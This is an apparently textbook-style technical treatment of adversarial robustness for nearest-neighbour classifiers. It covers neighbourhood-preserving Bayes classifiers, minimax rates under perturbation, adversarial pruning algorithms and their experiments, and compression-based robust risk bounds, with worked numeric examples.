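In their 2021 paper, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri object to using a single radius for all inputs. In the example with three groups, a radius of 3 is too large for the groups at 0 and 2, and a radius of 0.9 is far smaller than is possible at 12. They propose the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, which doesn't require choosing a radius. Where data occur, it predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier. Everywhere else, it predicts the label that the Bayes classifier gives at the nearest location where data occur. In the example, its boundaries are at 1 and 7, halfway between neighbouring groups, and the robustness radii at 0, 2 and 12 are 1, 1 and 5.

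They measure its robustness on the regions of varying size from their work on noisy labels, here at full size (κ = 1). Each region extends from its input halfway to the inputs that the Bayes classifier labels differently. They prove that the astuteness on these regions equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, so this kind of robustness does not reduce accuracy. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input.

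The second result does not rule out increasing one group's robustness radius without reducing any other's. Moving the boundary in the example from 7 to 3 raises the radius at 12 from 5 to 9. The radius at 2 stays at 1, because the boundary at 1 was already that close. The region around 2 shrinks, which is consistent with the theorem. At radius 6, this change raises astuteness from 0 to 0.4.

A classifier can also have high astuteness on regions of varying size when it has hardly any protection against perturbation. On the oscillating distribution, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier is the Bayes classifier itself, because data occur everywhere in [0, 1]. Its astuteness on these regions is 82%, but no region extends more than 0.0125 from its input, and an adversary with radius 0.1 can still change every prediction.

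k-NN converges to the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier under the conditions already given for noisy labels: k/n must tend to 0, and k must grow faster than log n. In the example with three groups, take n = 10,000 and k = 100. The groups then contain about 1,000, 5,000 and 4,000 training points. All 100 neighbours of any location come from the nearest group, so k-NN puts its boundaries at 1 and 7 without any information about the adversary.

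The general theorem behind this result covers any weighted vote and also allows for data on different scales. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri take the smallest ball around each location that contains a given share of the data, and require the total weight on training points outside that ball to vanish, whatever the share. The ball is small where data are dense and large where they are sparse, so the votes don't have to come from within a fixed distance.

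Since k-NN approaches this classifier, more data won't make it r-optimal. In the example, its astuteness at radius 3 stays at 0.4, although 0.9 is possible. To approach the r-optimal classifier, one first has to thin the training set by adversarial pruning, which solves the same optimisation problem on the training points.

The r-optimal classifier is the better target when we know how far an adversary can move an input and attacks are frequent, as with a filter that people constantly try to evade. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier makes more sense when most inputs are unaltered, or when we have no good reason to prefer one radius to another.

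### The cost of a fixed radius

How much a fixed radius costs depends on how eta behaves near 1/2. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure this cost by the excess robust risk, which is a classifier's robust risk minus the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier. They first show that it has two parts. Let E be the classifier's ordinary excess risk, meaning its error without perturbation minus that of the Bayes classifier. Let B be the probability that a random input has a location within r that the classifier labels differently. Then for every classifier and every distribution,

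(E + B)/2 ≤ excess robust risk ≤ E + B.

The proof treats each input x separately. If the classifier gives the same label everywhere within r of x, the adversary cannot change the prediction, and x contributes only to ordinary excess risk. If both labels occur within r, the adversary can cause a mistake whatever the true label is, so the robust loss is 1. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability at most 1/2, so the excess over the Bayes error is between 1/2 and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the two inequalities.

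For eta(x) = x, the Bayes classifier has E = 0 and B = 2r. Its excess robust risk is r + r², which is between r and 2r.

Zhang and colleagues then ask how small the excess can be for the best learning rule on the worst distribution of a certain kind. Statisticians call this the minimax rate. The kind of distribution depends on two numbers. The smoothness β limits how fast eta changes: for β up to 1, eta may differ between two inputs by at most a constant times their distance to the power β. The margin exponent α limits how often labels are close to a coin toss, because eta may be within t of 1/2 for at most a constant times t^α of the inputs. The data must also fill a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly. If αβ is below 1, the minimax rate is of order

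n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the statistical error from learning from n examples, and is the same as without an adversary. The second term is the error added by perturbation, and is r if αβ is above 1.

For β = 1 and α = 0.5, perturbation adds r^0.75 to the risk, leaving out constants, which is 0.032 at r = 0.01. This exceeds r because eta can cross 1/2 in several narrow bands. Suppose a band has width h, and eta rises above 1/2 and falls below it by about h inside the band. A classifier can predict one label throughout the band, which adds about h² to its ordinary excess risk. Or it can follow eta, which lets the adversary flip its predictions on inputs within r of the switch and adds about r to its adversarial risk. The band does the most damage for its width when these two increases are equal, at h = √r = 0.1. With α = 0.5, the data can contain about three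 such bands, and each adds at least about 0.01 to the risk whichever option the classifier takes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case this shortfall remains at the same order even with exact knowledge of the distribution, so it doesn't come from a lack of data. When the distribution is known, the shortfall is the gap between the accuracy of the Bayes classifier and the astuteness of the r-optimal one.

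The dimension determines when more data stops helping. For r = 0.01, the statistical term falls to 0.032 at about 1,000 training points on a line, 10,000 in the plane and a trillion in ten dimensions. Beyond that, the perturbation term dominates. In ten dimensions, the shortage of data therefore matters more than perturbation for any realistic training set.

When eta is smoother in some coordinates than in others, the statistical term depends on the harmonic mean of the coordinates' smoothness, but the perturbation term depends only on the least smooth coordinate. For example, suppose there are two coordinates, both with smoothness 0.5, and α = 0.5. Raising the smoothness of one coordinate to 1 improves the statistical term from n^(−0.25) to n^(−0.3), but the perturbation term stays at r^0.5.

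Zhang and colleagues attain these rates with a local polynomial classifier, which divides the cube into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box, and predicts "positive" where the polynomial is at least 1/2. For β = 1, the sides of the boxes must be at least of order √r, or about 0.1 when r = 0.01. Boxes this wide smooth away bands that are too narrow to be worth following. In practice β is unknown, so a second version tries many box sizes and keeps the one with the lowest robust loss on held-out examples.

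### What robustness costs in accuracy

Wider boxes reduce the number of inputs that the adversary can flip, but they also erase real detail in eta. Zhang and colleagues calculate the resulting trade-off for β up to 1 and αβ below 1. They limit a rule's ordinary excess risk to some budget, and then find the lowest worst-case excess robust risk within it. For β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, with constants again omitted and enough data to ignore the statistical term, the results are:

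| Budget for ordinary excess risk | Excess robust risk |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.1 |
| 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Requiring a classifier to be nearly as accurate as the Bayes classifier thus roughly triples the risk that perturbation adds. The effect is milder if the radius shrinks as the sample grows. For data on a line with r = n^(−1/2), the best excess robust risk is of order n^(−3/8), while rules with the best rate for ordinary risk can only achieve n^(−1/3). Both tend to 0, and their ratio, n^(1/24), is only about 1.8 for a million training points.

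A simulation with 400 training points shows a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues chose the box size once by ordinary error on held-out data and once by robust loss. The advantage of choosing by robust loss, measured in excess robust risk, grew with the radius, while ordinary excess risk rose only modestly.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 result, in which robustness doesn't reduce accuracy, is consistent with this. In their setting, the region in which the adversary can move an input never crosses the decision boundary, and the closer the input is to the boundary, the less the region extends in that direction. With a fixed radius, the adversary can push inputs near the boundary across it, which is why robustness then reduces accuracy.

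### Weaker attacks, and what k-NN can attain

Weaker attacks add much less error, and k-NN is known to attain the best rate against them. *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) considers test inputs moved a fixed distance r in a random direction. The added error is then of order r^(β(1+α)). For β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, this is r^1.5, or 0.001, compared with 0.032 in the worst case. The same rate holds for an attack that uses the true eta but not the fitted classifier.

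The difference arises mainly at inputs where eta is close to 1/2. An adversary who doesn't know the true label gains almost nothing by pushing such an input across the boundary, since either prediction is wrong about half the time. A worst-case adversary, who knows the label, can force the wrong prediction every time. For eta(x) = x and r = 0.05, random moves add 0.0025 to the error of the Bayes classifier, always moving the input towards the boundary adds 0.005, and the worst-case attack adds 0.0525.

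Xing and colleagues also use their result to analyse a computationally faster variant of k-NN, which relabels every training point by the vote of its k nearest neighbours and then runs 1-NN on the new labels. Its prediction at x is what k-NN would predict at the training point nearest to x, so it behaves like k-NN on an input that has moved by about n^(−1/d). If eta is smooth enough, this move adds an error of order n^(−2/d), whereas the total excess error of k-NN is of order n^(−4/(d+4)). The variant therefore converges more slowly than k-NN in more than four dimensions. With a million training points in ten dimensions, n^(−2/d) is 0.063 and n^(−4/(d+4)) is 0.019.

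No nearest-neighbour rule is known to attain the minimax rate under worst-case attacks. Zhang and colleagues prove this rate only for their local polynomial classifier. They also tested two nearest-neighbour rules, k-NN after adversarial pruning and the 1-NN defence of Wang and colleagues. In simulations with up to 600 training points in the plane, both had higher robust risk than the local polynomial classifier at small and moderate perturbation radii.

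Their trade-off also rules out k-NN with k chosen for accuracy as the best classifier against perturbation. Xing and colleagues show that k-NN attains the best ordinary rate with this choice of k, so with enough data its ordinary excess risk falls below 0.001 in the example with r = 0.01. By the trade-off, its excess robust risk must then be of order 0.1 on some distributions, about three times the optimum.

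To do better, k-NN would presumably have to average over neighbourhoods about as wide as the boxes of the local polynomial. For r = 0.01 and β = 1, that width is about 0.1, so k would have to be a fixed share of the training set, roughly 10% on a line and 1% in the plane. Since k/n would then not tend to 0, the rule would no longer be consistent. Whether it would attain the worst-case rate is an open question.

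## Which training points should be removed to gain robustness?

1-NN is robust up to a radius r if differently labelled training points are more than 2r apart and test inputs lie close to the training data. The aim is therefore to remove as few points as possible to create this separation between classes. When there are two classes, a fast algorithm finds the points to remove, and k-NN on the rest approaches the highest astuteness that any classifier can have at radius r. However, someone has to choose r in advance, and pruning with a large r can delete whole groups of examples.

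### Removing the fewest points

Adversarial pruning, a method from Yang and colleagues, links every two training points that have different labels and are at most 2r apart. It then deletes a minimum vertex cover, which is the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every link. Any classifier can then train on the remaining points.

Suppose the negative training points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, the positive ones are at 7, 9 and 10, and r = 1. The point at 8 is within 2 of all three positive points, and no other pair with different labels is that close, so pruning deletes only the point at 8. This moves the decision boundary nearest to 7 from 7.5 to 5, halfway between 3 and 7, and raises the robustness radius at 7 from 0.5 to 2.

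After pruning, 1-NN has a robustness radius greater than r at every remaining training point. By the triangle-inequality certificate, a test input at distance h from one of these points has a robustness radius greater than r − h.

Kontorovich and Weiss had already used the same deletion step to improve accuracy. Their algorithm picks the separation that gives the best error bound, whereas adversarial pruning sets it to twice the perturbation radius the classifier must withstand.

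### Why two classes are easy

A matching is a set of links in which no two share a point. Pruning must delete at least one end of each link in a matching, so it must delete at least as many points as the largest matching has links. With two classes, every link joins a positive point to a negative one, and by König's theorem this many deletions are then enough.

A largest matching determines which points to delete. The search starts from every positive point that the matching leaves out and follows its links to negative points. From each of these negative points, it goes to the partner in the matching, which is positive, and repeats until it reaches no new points. The points to delete are the negative points reached and the positive points not reached.

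In the example, one largest matching contains only the link between 8 and 7. It leaves out 9 and 10. Both lead to 8, which leads to its partner, 7. The procedure has then reached every positive point and one negative point, 8, which it deletes.

This always works for two reasons. First, if a positive point stays, the procedure has reached and deleted every negative point linked to it, so no link survives. Second, each deleted point belongs to a different pair of the matching, since a reached negative point without a partner would mean that a larger matching exists. The fastest method that Yang and colleagues cite, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, takes time of order m√n for n points and m links.

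With three classes the argument fails. If three points with different labels are close together, a matching can contain only one link, but two of the points must be removed. Finding the smallest set of points to remove is then NP-hard. A simple approximation is to pick any remaining link, delete both of its ends, and repeat. At least one end of each chosen link had to be removed anyway, so this deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. The remaining points are still r-separated, so the classifier keeps its robustness, but it may lose more accuracy than it needs to. Hanneke and colleagues note that such an approximation also makes consistency harder to prove. If 10% of the points must be removed, it might delete 20%, however large the training set is.

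### Protecting confident points

Two years before the published version of adversarial pruning, Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset but rejected it as unstable, even for large training sets. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2], with positive labels below 1 and negative labels above. To leave a gap of 2r between the classes, pruning can delete points on either side of 1 or on both sides. All these choices remove about the same number of points, so which subset is largest depends on the random sample, and the boundary can end up anywhere between 1 − r and 1 + r. Astuteness is about the same for all of these boundaries, but some of them mislabel inputs near 1 that a boundary at 1 would get right.

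Wang and colleagues therefore protect some points from deletion. Their algorithm has two parameters besides r, a confidence margin Δ and a failure probability δ:

1. At every training point, take a vote among the k = 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ² nearest training points. If the share of positive labels is above 1/2 + Δ, record "positive". If it is below 1/2 − Δ, record "negative". Otherwise record nothing.
2. Protect a training point if the recorded label is its own label, and every training point within distance r has the same recorded label.
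3. Find the largest subset that includes all protected points and in which differently labelled points are more than r apart. Run 1-NN on this subset.

Protected points never conflict with each other. If a negative point lies within r of a protected positive point, the vote at the negative point was positive, so the negative point can't be protected. The last step can therefore delete every point that conflicts with a protected point and use matching on the rest.

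The final classifier is 1-NN, and the vote among k neighbours takes place only during training, at the n training points. The proof therefore has to rule out only n wrong votes, so k doesn't depend on the dimension. For n = 60,000, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, k is 4,890, far below the 210,000 neighbours required for ordinary k-NN with 784 coordinates.

Their theorem covers an input x if two conditions hold for some margin τ. First, there must be enough data within τ of x that the training set almost certainly includes a point there. Second, eta must stay on the same side of 1/2, by more than Δ, around every location within r + τ of x. Under these conditions, 1-NN on the reduced training set has a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ at x, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

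The stated radius is too large by a factor of two. Wang and colleagues use "r-separated" to mean more than r apart, not more than 2r. The proof shows that a protected point lies within τ of x, so every kept point with the other label is more than r − τ from x. The certificate then gives a radius of r/2 − τ. The error arises because the proof covers only moves of size τ.

A counterexample shows that the theorem itself is wrong, not just its proof. Suppose a quarter of the data are positive and spread evenly over [0, 1], the rest are negative and spread evenly over (1, 2], and r = 0.2. Positive points are scarcer near the border, so the algorithm deletes those between 0.8 and 1, which puts the boundary at about 0.9. The input 0.78 meets the theorem's conditions for τ = 0.01, so its robustness radius should be at least 0.18, but it is about 0.12.

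Running the algorithm with 2r in place of r repairs this and gives a radius of r − τ, but the confident region then has to extend 2r + τ around x. (The proof also needs eta to clear the threshold by some margin. If the expected share of positive labels is only just above 1/2 + Δ, about half of the votes fall short.)

### What the protection changes

Wang and colleagues want a classifier that is robust wherever the Bayes classifier is, while Yang and colleagues want the r-optimal classifier. The following example shows how much the two can differ. Inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], eta is 0.9 between 0.29 and 0.71 and 0 elsewhere, and the adversary has a radius of 0.1. Both methods remove points until the classes are more than 0.2 apart. For a very large training set, the results are:

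| Classifier | Accuracy | Astuteness at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 1-NN after pruning with protected points | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1-NN after adversarial pruning | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The votes within 0.2 of the middle are all confidently positive, so the first method protects a narrow strip of positive points around 0.5 and deletes every negative point within 0.2 of that strip. Adversarial pruning instead deletes all the positive points, because this keeps slightly more of the data, and the resulting classifier always predicts "negative". This classifier has the highest possible astuteness, two percentage points above the first method's, but its accuracy is 18 points lower. The first method seems preferable here unless nearly every input is under attack.

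### Why pruning approaches the best astuteness

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) prove that adversarial pruning followed by k-NN is r-consistent for every distribution with two classes, even if the classes overlap, provided that k/n tends to 0 and the input space is totally bounded. This allows k to stay at 1. Without pruning, k-NN with any fixed k is not r-consistent when labels are noisy, but pruning removes the conflicting labels before k-NN is applied. If the probability of a positive label is 0.9 everywhere, pruning a large training set deletes the negative points, and 1-NN reaches an astuteness of 0.9 instead of falling to 0.

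The proof first shows that pruning keeps enough points. The training points that the r-optimal classifier gets robustly right form an r-separated subset. Pruning keeps the largest such subset, so the fraction of training points it keeps is at least about the best possible astuteness.

It then shows that k-NN is robustly correct at nearly all kept points. Pruning never deletes more than half of the training set, because all points of the larger class form a separated subset. Finitely many small balls cover nearly all of the data, and nearly all kept points lie in balls that contain more than k kept points. The neighbours that vote at these points are therefore close by and all have the right label, as on r-separated distributions.

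The proof must still extend the result from the training set to new inputs. The training labels decided which points stayed, so success on the training set could be misleading, as with compression. But if k-NN is robust at one point of a small ball, it is nearly as robust everywhere in that ball, so it is enough to consider which balls are robustly positive and which are robustly negative. With s balls there are 2^s possible sets of each kind, and with enough data the share of examples in every set is close to the set's true probability.

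The published proof requires a number of examples proportional to s · 4^s, but Hoeffding's inequality shows that far fewer are enough. For s = 100, about 15,000 examples make all the shares accurate to within 0.05 with 99% probability. The number of balls can still grow exponentially with the dimension. The theorem also assumes that pruning finds the largest separated subset, so it doesn't cover the approximation used for three or more classes.

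### Experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm on three tasks:

- the half-moon dataset, with 2,000 training points in the plane and noise of standard deviation 0.2
- images of the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with 1,000 training images of each digit and 784 pixels per image
- Abalone, where the classifier has to tell from 7 physical measurements whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years, with 500 training examples

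They compared the algorithm with ordinary 1-NN and with two forms of adversarial training, which adds perturbed copies of the training points under their original labels. Two attacks used full knowledge of the classifier, and two others used a substitute trained to imitate it. Under attack, the algorithm was more accurate than all the other methods on half-moon and Abalone at every radius tested. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate at small radii, but under the two full-knowledge attacks it was more accurate at large ones. At a Euclidean radius of 3, it still classified a fair share of digits correctly, although the effective attacks produced digits that even people found ambiguous.

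Wang and colleagues plotted these accuracies without tabulating them, but the substitute classifiers suggest how much accuracy pruning loses when there is no attack. A kernel classifier that imitated the pruned rule was 95.4% accurate on unperturbed digits, compared with 98.9% for one that imitated ordinary 1-NN.

It is also unclear how much the protection contributed. The experiments used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, so a vote counted as confident only if more than 95% of the neighbours agreed. Each vote used about 157 neighbours, or about 136 on Abalone, which is over a quarter of that training set. Abalone's labels are so noisy that few points can have passed this test, and the method was probably close to plain pruning on that dataset.

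Yang and colleagues used stronger attacks, and for 1-NN they computed the nearest adversarial example exactly. They tested nine two-class datasets, first reducing the images to 25 features. They scaled features to lie between 0 and 1 and measured perturbations in the maximum-coordinate norm. The last two columns below give the average distance to the nearest adversarial example over 100 correctly classified test inputs. They pruned with r = 0.3.

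| Dataset | Points kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 93% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 0.151 | 0.249 |
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.137 | 0.193 |
| Covertype | 71% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 61% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Dress or sandal | 87% | 100% | 98.0% | 0.075 | 0.089 |
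| Fourclass | 68% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.090 | 0.278 |
| Half-moon | 57% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0.058 | 0.161 |
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 86% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.070 | 0.097 |

The distance grew on every dataset, by a factor of between 1.2 and 4.7. The results on Australian and Cancer are the most encouraging, because robustness improved there by 65% and 41% with no loss of accuracy. (With 200 test examples, differences of a point or two mean little.)

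The largest gains are harder to interpret because a classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples, so a classifier can score well on this measure by becoming nearly constant. The biggest gain was on Diabetes, where pruning at r = 0.3 kept 379 points. At r = 0.5 it kept 370, and 3-NN then predicted the same label for every input. 1-NN was 66% accurate at both settings, so it was probably close to constant at r = 0.3 as well. Astuteness would have been a better measure.

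The values of r in these experiments may also not match the definition. If features lie between 0 and 1, no two inputs are more than 1 apart in the maximum-coordinate norm, so pruning at r = 0.5 should have deleted one class entirely. But it kept 8,139 of the 12,000 images of dresses and sandals, more than the 6,000 in either class. The reported r seems to be the separation itself, which would make the target radius half as large.

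Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets, likely in part because a perturbed copy keeps its old label even when it lands among points of the other class, which creates new conflicts. Wang and colleagues' defence helped on all nine, but it did worse than adversarial pruning on five and equally well on the other four. Identical scores would be expected if no points in those four datasets qualified for protection. For 3-NN, pruning increased the distance to adversarial examples by a factor of 1.1 to 3.3, although the attack used to measure this is approximate and can miss closer examples.

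Neither paper measured how astuteness changes as the training set grows, but Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did, on half-moons with noise of standard deviation 0.08. They pruned the training set at r = 0.1 and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to 0.09. The astuteness of 1-NN approached about 0.8, compared with 0.7 for a histogram on the same pruned data. They did not plot 1-NN without pruning or the best possible astuteness, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.2 any classifier could recover.

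### Pruning, condensing and editing

Condensing mostly removes points far from the other class, whereas pruning removes only points close to it. Applied to the eight training points from the pruning example in the order given, Hart's rule keeps those at 0, 7, 8 and 9. Because the conflicting point at 8 remains, the radius at 7 stays at 0.5. The rule also discards the point at 3, and the radius there falls from 2 to 0.5.

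Wilson's editing, which deletes points that their neighbours outvote, is more similar to pruning. With three neighbours, it also deletes only the point at 8. But editing depends on the order of the neighbours and not on their distances, so each method can delete points that the other keeps.

Suppose the negative points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the positive points are at 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. No point is outvoted by its neighbours, so editing deletes nothing, and the radius at both 3 and 4.5 is 0.75. Pruning with r = 1 must delete one of the points at 3 and 4.5. If it deletes 4.5, the boundary moves from 3.75 to 4.25, which raises the radius at 3 to 1.25 and lowers it at 4.5 to 0.25. An adversary with radius 1 can then flip only one of the eight original points, down from two.

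Conversely, suppose the only positive points are at 20 and 20.5, with the same four negative points. Editing deletes both positive points because two of the three nearest neighbours of each are negative, whereas pruning with r = 1 keeps them because they are 17 away from the other class.

Pruning doesn't compress the training set much, since it keeps at least half of the points. It can be a first step towards compression, and *Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* describes an earlier method that separates the classes and then thins the remaining points to a net. But compressing the pruned set can undo the gain in robustness. In the eight-point example, after pruning deletes 8, Hart's rule keeps only 0 and 7, and the radius at 3 is again 0.5.

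### Choosing the radius

Pruning leaves conflicts if the radius is too small, while too large a radius deletes good data. In the eight-point example, pruning deletes one point at r = 1 and three at r = 3. At r = 5, every negative point is within 10 of every positive one, so pruning deletes the entire smaller class and 1-NN always predicts "negative". Pruning at r = 0.5 also left only one label, or nearly so, on the half-moon, Fourclass and shirts datasets, and accuracy fell to between 48% and 57%.

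Wang and colleagues chose r by accuracy on held-out data under the strongest attack in each experiment. This is reasonable if that attack resembles what the classifier will face, but it makes the choice depend on a guess about the adversary. The same radius also applies to the whole input space, even if the classes are close together in one place and far apart in another.

Rare groups are most at risk, because pruning deletes whichever side of a conflict has fewer points. In the earlier example with groups at 0, 2 and 12, pruning at r = 3 deletes the whole positive group at 0, which is 10% of the data. The classifier then mislabels every example in that group, even without an attack. Overall accuracy is still 90%, so the loss is easy to miss unless one checks which points pruning deleted.

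The distance must also take enough different values to separate close pairs from distant ones. If all features are 0 or 1, any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in the maximum-coordinate norm. Pruning then deletes a whole class if 2r is at least 1, and otherwise removes only conflicts between identical inputs. Yang and colleagues avoid this by converting binary features into continuous ones with principal component analysis, but the radius then applies to the new features, not the original input.

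## Do compression guarantees hold for perturbed inputs?

Compression guarantees hold for perturbed inputs provided that the classifier rebuilt from the kept points correctly labels the training examples and every allowed perturbation of them. A fine enough net meets this condition when the classes are well separated, but the number of points it must keep rises steeply as the perturbation radius approaches half the distance between the classes. General theorems on robust learning use compression in the same way, but they assume a restricted class of classifiers that excludes unrestricted 1-NN.

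### From ordinary loss to robust loss

The ordinary compression bound treats the n − N examples outside the kept subset as a test set. Montasser and colleagues show that the argument still works with robust loss, which is 0 for an example if no allowed perturbation causes it to be misclassified and 1 otherwise. Suppose the classifier rebuilt from a fixed choice of positions in the training set has robust risk above ε. Each of the other examples then has robust loss 1 with probability above ε, so the probability that they all have robust loss 0 is at most (1 − ε)^(n−N), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

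Only this test uses the condition of zero robust loss. If the rebuilt classifier only had to label the other examples correctly, the test would not cover perturbations of them. The number of possible perturbations doesn't matter, even if it is infinite, because an example's robust loss is still either 0 or 1 and depends only on that example and the classifier.

Their lemma bounds the robust risk by (N ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − N). It allows the rebuilt classifier to depend on the order of the kept examples, so the proof has to allow for n^N ordered choices. Ties aside, 1-NN ignores the order, so we can count subsets instead and get the same bound as for ordinary loss:

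[N ln(en/N) + ln(n/δ)] / (n − N).

For n = 100,000, N = 100 and 95% confidence, it is 0.81%, compared with about 1.2% for the published lemma.

In the earlier example, Hart's rule keeps two of 10,000 training points, and the boundary is near 3.5. All training points therefore withstand perturbations of size 0.4, so the robust risk at that radius is at most 0.33% with 99% confidence. At radius 1.9, the bound no longer applies because many training points fail the condition.

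The radius can be chosen after seeing the data. For a fixed choice of positions, let r0 be the smallest radius at which the robust risk reaches ε. A classifier that passes all its tests at a larger radius also passes them at r0, so the limit of (1 − ε)^(n−N) covers every radius at once. This extension isn't in the published lemma, but it follows from the same proof. If the least robust training example has a robustness radius of 0.12, the bound limits the share of new examples that a perturbation smaller than 0.12 can flip.

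If we know only that one particular attack fails on every training example, the same proof bounds how often that attack succeeds on new examples, but not how often a stronger attack would.

### What a net guarantees

Suppose training points with different labels are at least D apart, and we build a net with γ < D by keeping each training point that is more than γ from every point already kept. Each training point is then within γ of a kept point with the same label and at least D from every kept point with a different label. By the triangle-inequality certificate, 1-NN on the net labels every training point correctly under all perturbations smaller than (D − γ)/2.

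In the example with negatives at 0 to 3 and positives at 7 to 10, D is 4. A net with γ = 1 keeps 0, 2, 7 and 9 and guarantees a radius of 1.5. The robustness radius at 3 is exactly 1.5, so the guarantee can't be improved here.

This guarantee is derived from *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*, which proves only that the net labels the unperturbed training points correctly. Combined with the compression bound for robust loss, the guarantee extends to new inputs, even if some of them are not close to a training point.

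To withstand perturbations smaller than r, the net needs γ = D − 2r. Suppose the inputs lie in a square of side 1, distances are in the maximum-coordinate norm, and D = 0.3. Dividing the square into boxes of side γ leaves at most one prototype per box, so the net has at most about 1/γ² prototypes. With n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the bounds are:

| Radius r | γ | Prototypes | Bound on robust risk |
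|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.25% |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.81% |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | about 280 | 1.9% |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 12% |
| 0.145 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 37% |

Raising r from 0.10 to 0.14 takes 25 times as many prototypes. At r = 0.15, γ would be 0 and the net would keep every distinct training point. Dimension matters even more. In ten dimensions, the net could have up to 10 billion prototypes at r = 0.10, so the bound would be useless unless the data occupied only a small part of the cube. If the data lay along a straight segment of length 1, about 50 prototypes would be enough for r = 0.14, and the bound would be 0.44%.

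### Nets don't need the full penalty

These bounds are pessimistic because they allow for any method of choosing the subset. When γ is fixed in advance, deleting a training point that the net didn't keep leaves the net unchanged. Learning theorists call a compression scheme with this property stable.

A stability argument is much simpler. Suppose the classes are always at least D apart. We remove one training example, build the net on the rest, and test the classifier on every allowed perturbation of the removed example. If the full net didn't keep that example, removing it changes nothing, so the classifier still classifies all these perturbations correctly. Only the N prototypes that the full net keeps can fail when left out, so the robust risk, averaged over training sets, is at most the average of N/n, where n is the number of training examples. With n = 100,000, that is 0.1% for 100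 prototypes and 2.5% for 2,500.

For a guarantee with 95% confidence, we can divide the training set into 2N equal blocks. The kept points lie in at most N of them, and those N blocks alone produce the same net. The other half of the training set can serve as a test set. There are fewer than 4^N ways to choose the blocks, so, ignoring rounding, the robust risk is at most

2[N ln 4 + ln(n/δ)] / n.

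This lowers the bound from 0.81% to 0.31% for 100 prototypes, and from 12% to 7.0% for 2,500. The block argument is standard for ordinary loss, and it also applies to loss on perturbed inputs because it requires only that the loss be 0 or 1 for each example.

The improvement depends on the constants. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) proves a bound for compressed 1-NN under ordinary loss that also avoids the factor log n. When the classifier makes no training mistakes, the bound is 32(4N + ln(4e/δ))/n, or 13% for 100 prototypes. This is far worse than the basic bound of 0.81%, but the 2020 bound also covers classifiers that make training mistakes.

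None of these bounds covers prototypes that an algorithm moves during training, as in the classifiers of Voráček and Hein. Such prototypes can depend on the entire training set, so a few examples may not be enough to rebuild them.

### Pruned samples

Noisy classes are not separated, but adversarial pruning can separate them. Suppose pruning removes a share ν of the training points and leaves differently labelled points at least D apart. A net on the remaining points then has zero robust loss on them for perturbations smaller than (D − γ)/2. The removed points may all be errors, so we count them as such. As in the ordinary bound with training mistakes, the guarantee is then weaker, and the robust risk is at most

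ν · n/(n − N) + √( [N ln(en/N) + ln(n/δ)] / (2(n − N)) ).

Montasser and colleagues use a bound of this form for robust loss in general. The application to pruned nets is a derivation, but there is a similar result for ordinary loss. *Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* bounds the error of compressed 1-NN on (ν, t)-separated samples, which are samples whose classes can be made at least t apart by removing a fraction ν of the points.

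If pruning removes 5% of 100,000 points and the net keeps 100, the bound is 11.4%, compared with 0.81% when no points need removing. Most of the increase comes from the square-root term rather than the 5% itself. Chernoff's inequality lowers the bound to about 8.3% because it uses the fact that a small error rate varies less from sample to sample.

Compression also requires more pruning. Removing conflicts up to distance 2r is enough to make full 1-NN robust at radius r, but it may leave D barely above 2r, so γ must be almost 0. Using a net with spacing γ requires pruning until the classes are 2r + γ apart.

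For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], with negative labels below 1/2 and positive labels above, and r = 0.05. Pruning to a gap of 0.10 removes about 10% of the points, and no classifier has a robust risk below 10% on this data. Pruning to a gap of 0.15 removes about 15% but allows γ = 0.05, so around 17 prototypes are enough. The bound counts the extra 5% as errors even if the final classifier gets some of those points right.

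### Why 1-NN has infinite VC dimension

Most general theorems on robust learning start from a class of classifiers, such as all those that divide the plane with a straight line. The class shatters a set of inputs if, however we label those inputs, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

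Classifiers that predict "positive" above some threshold on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Without an adversary, a class can be learned from a number of examples that doesn't depend on the distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

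1-NN can shatter any finite set of distinct inputs by storing them with the desired labels. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, and a theorem that requires a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension gives no guarantee for it.

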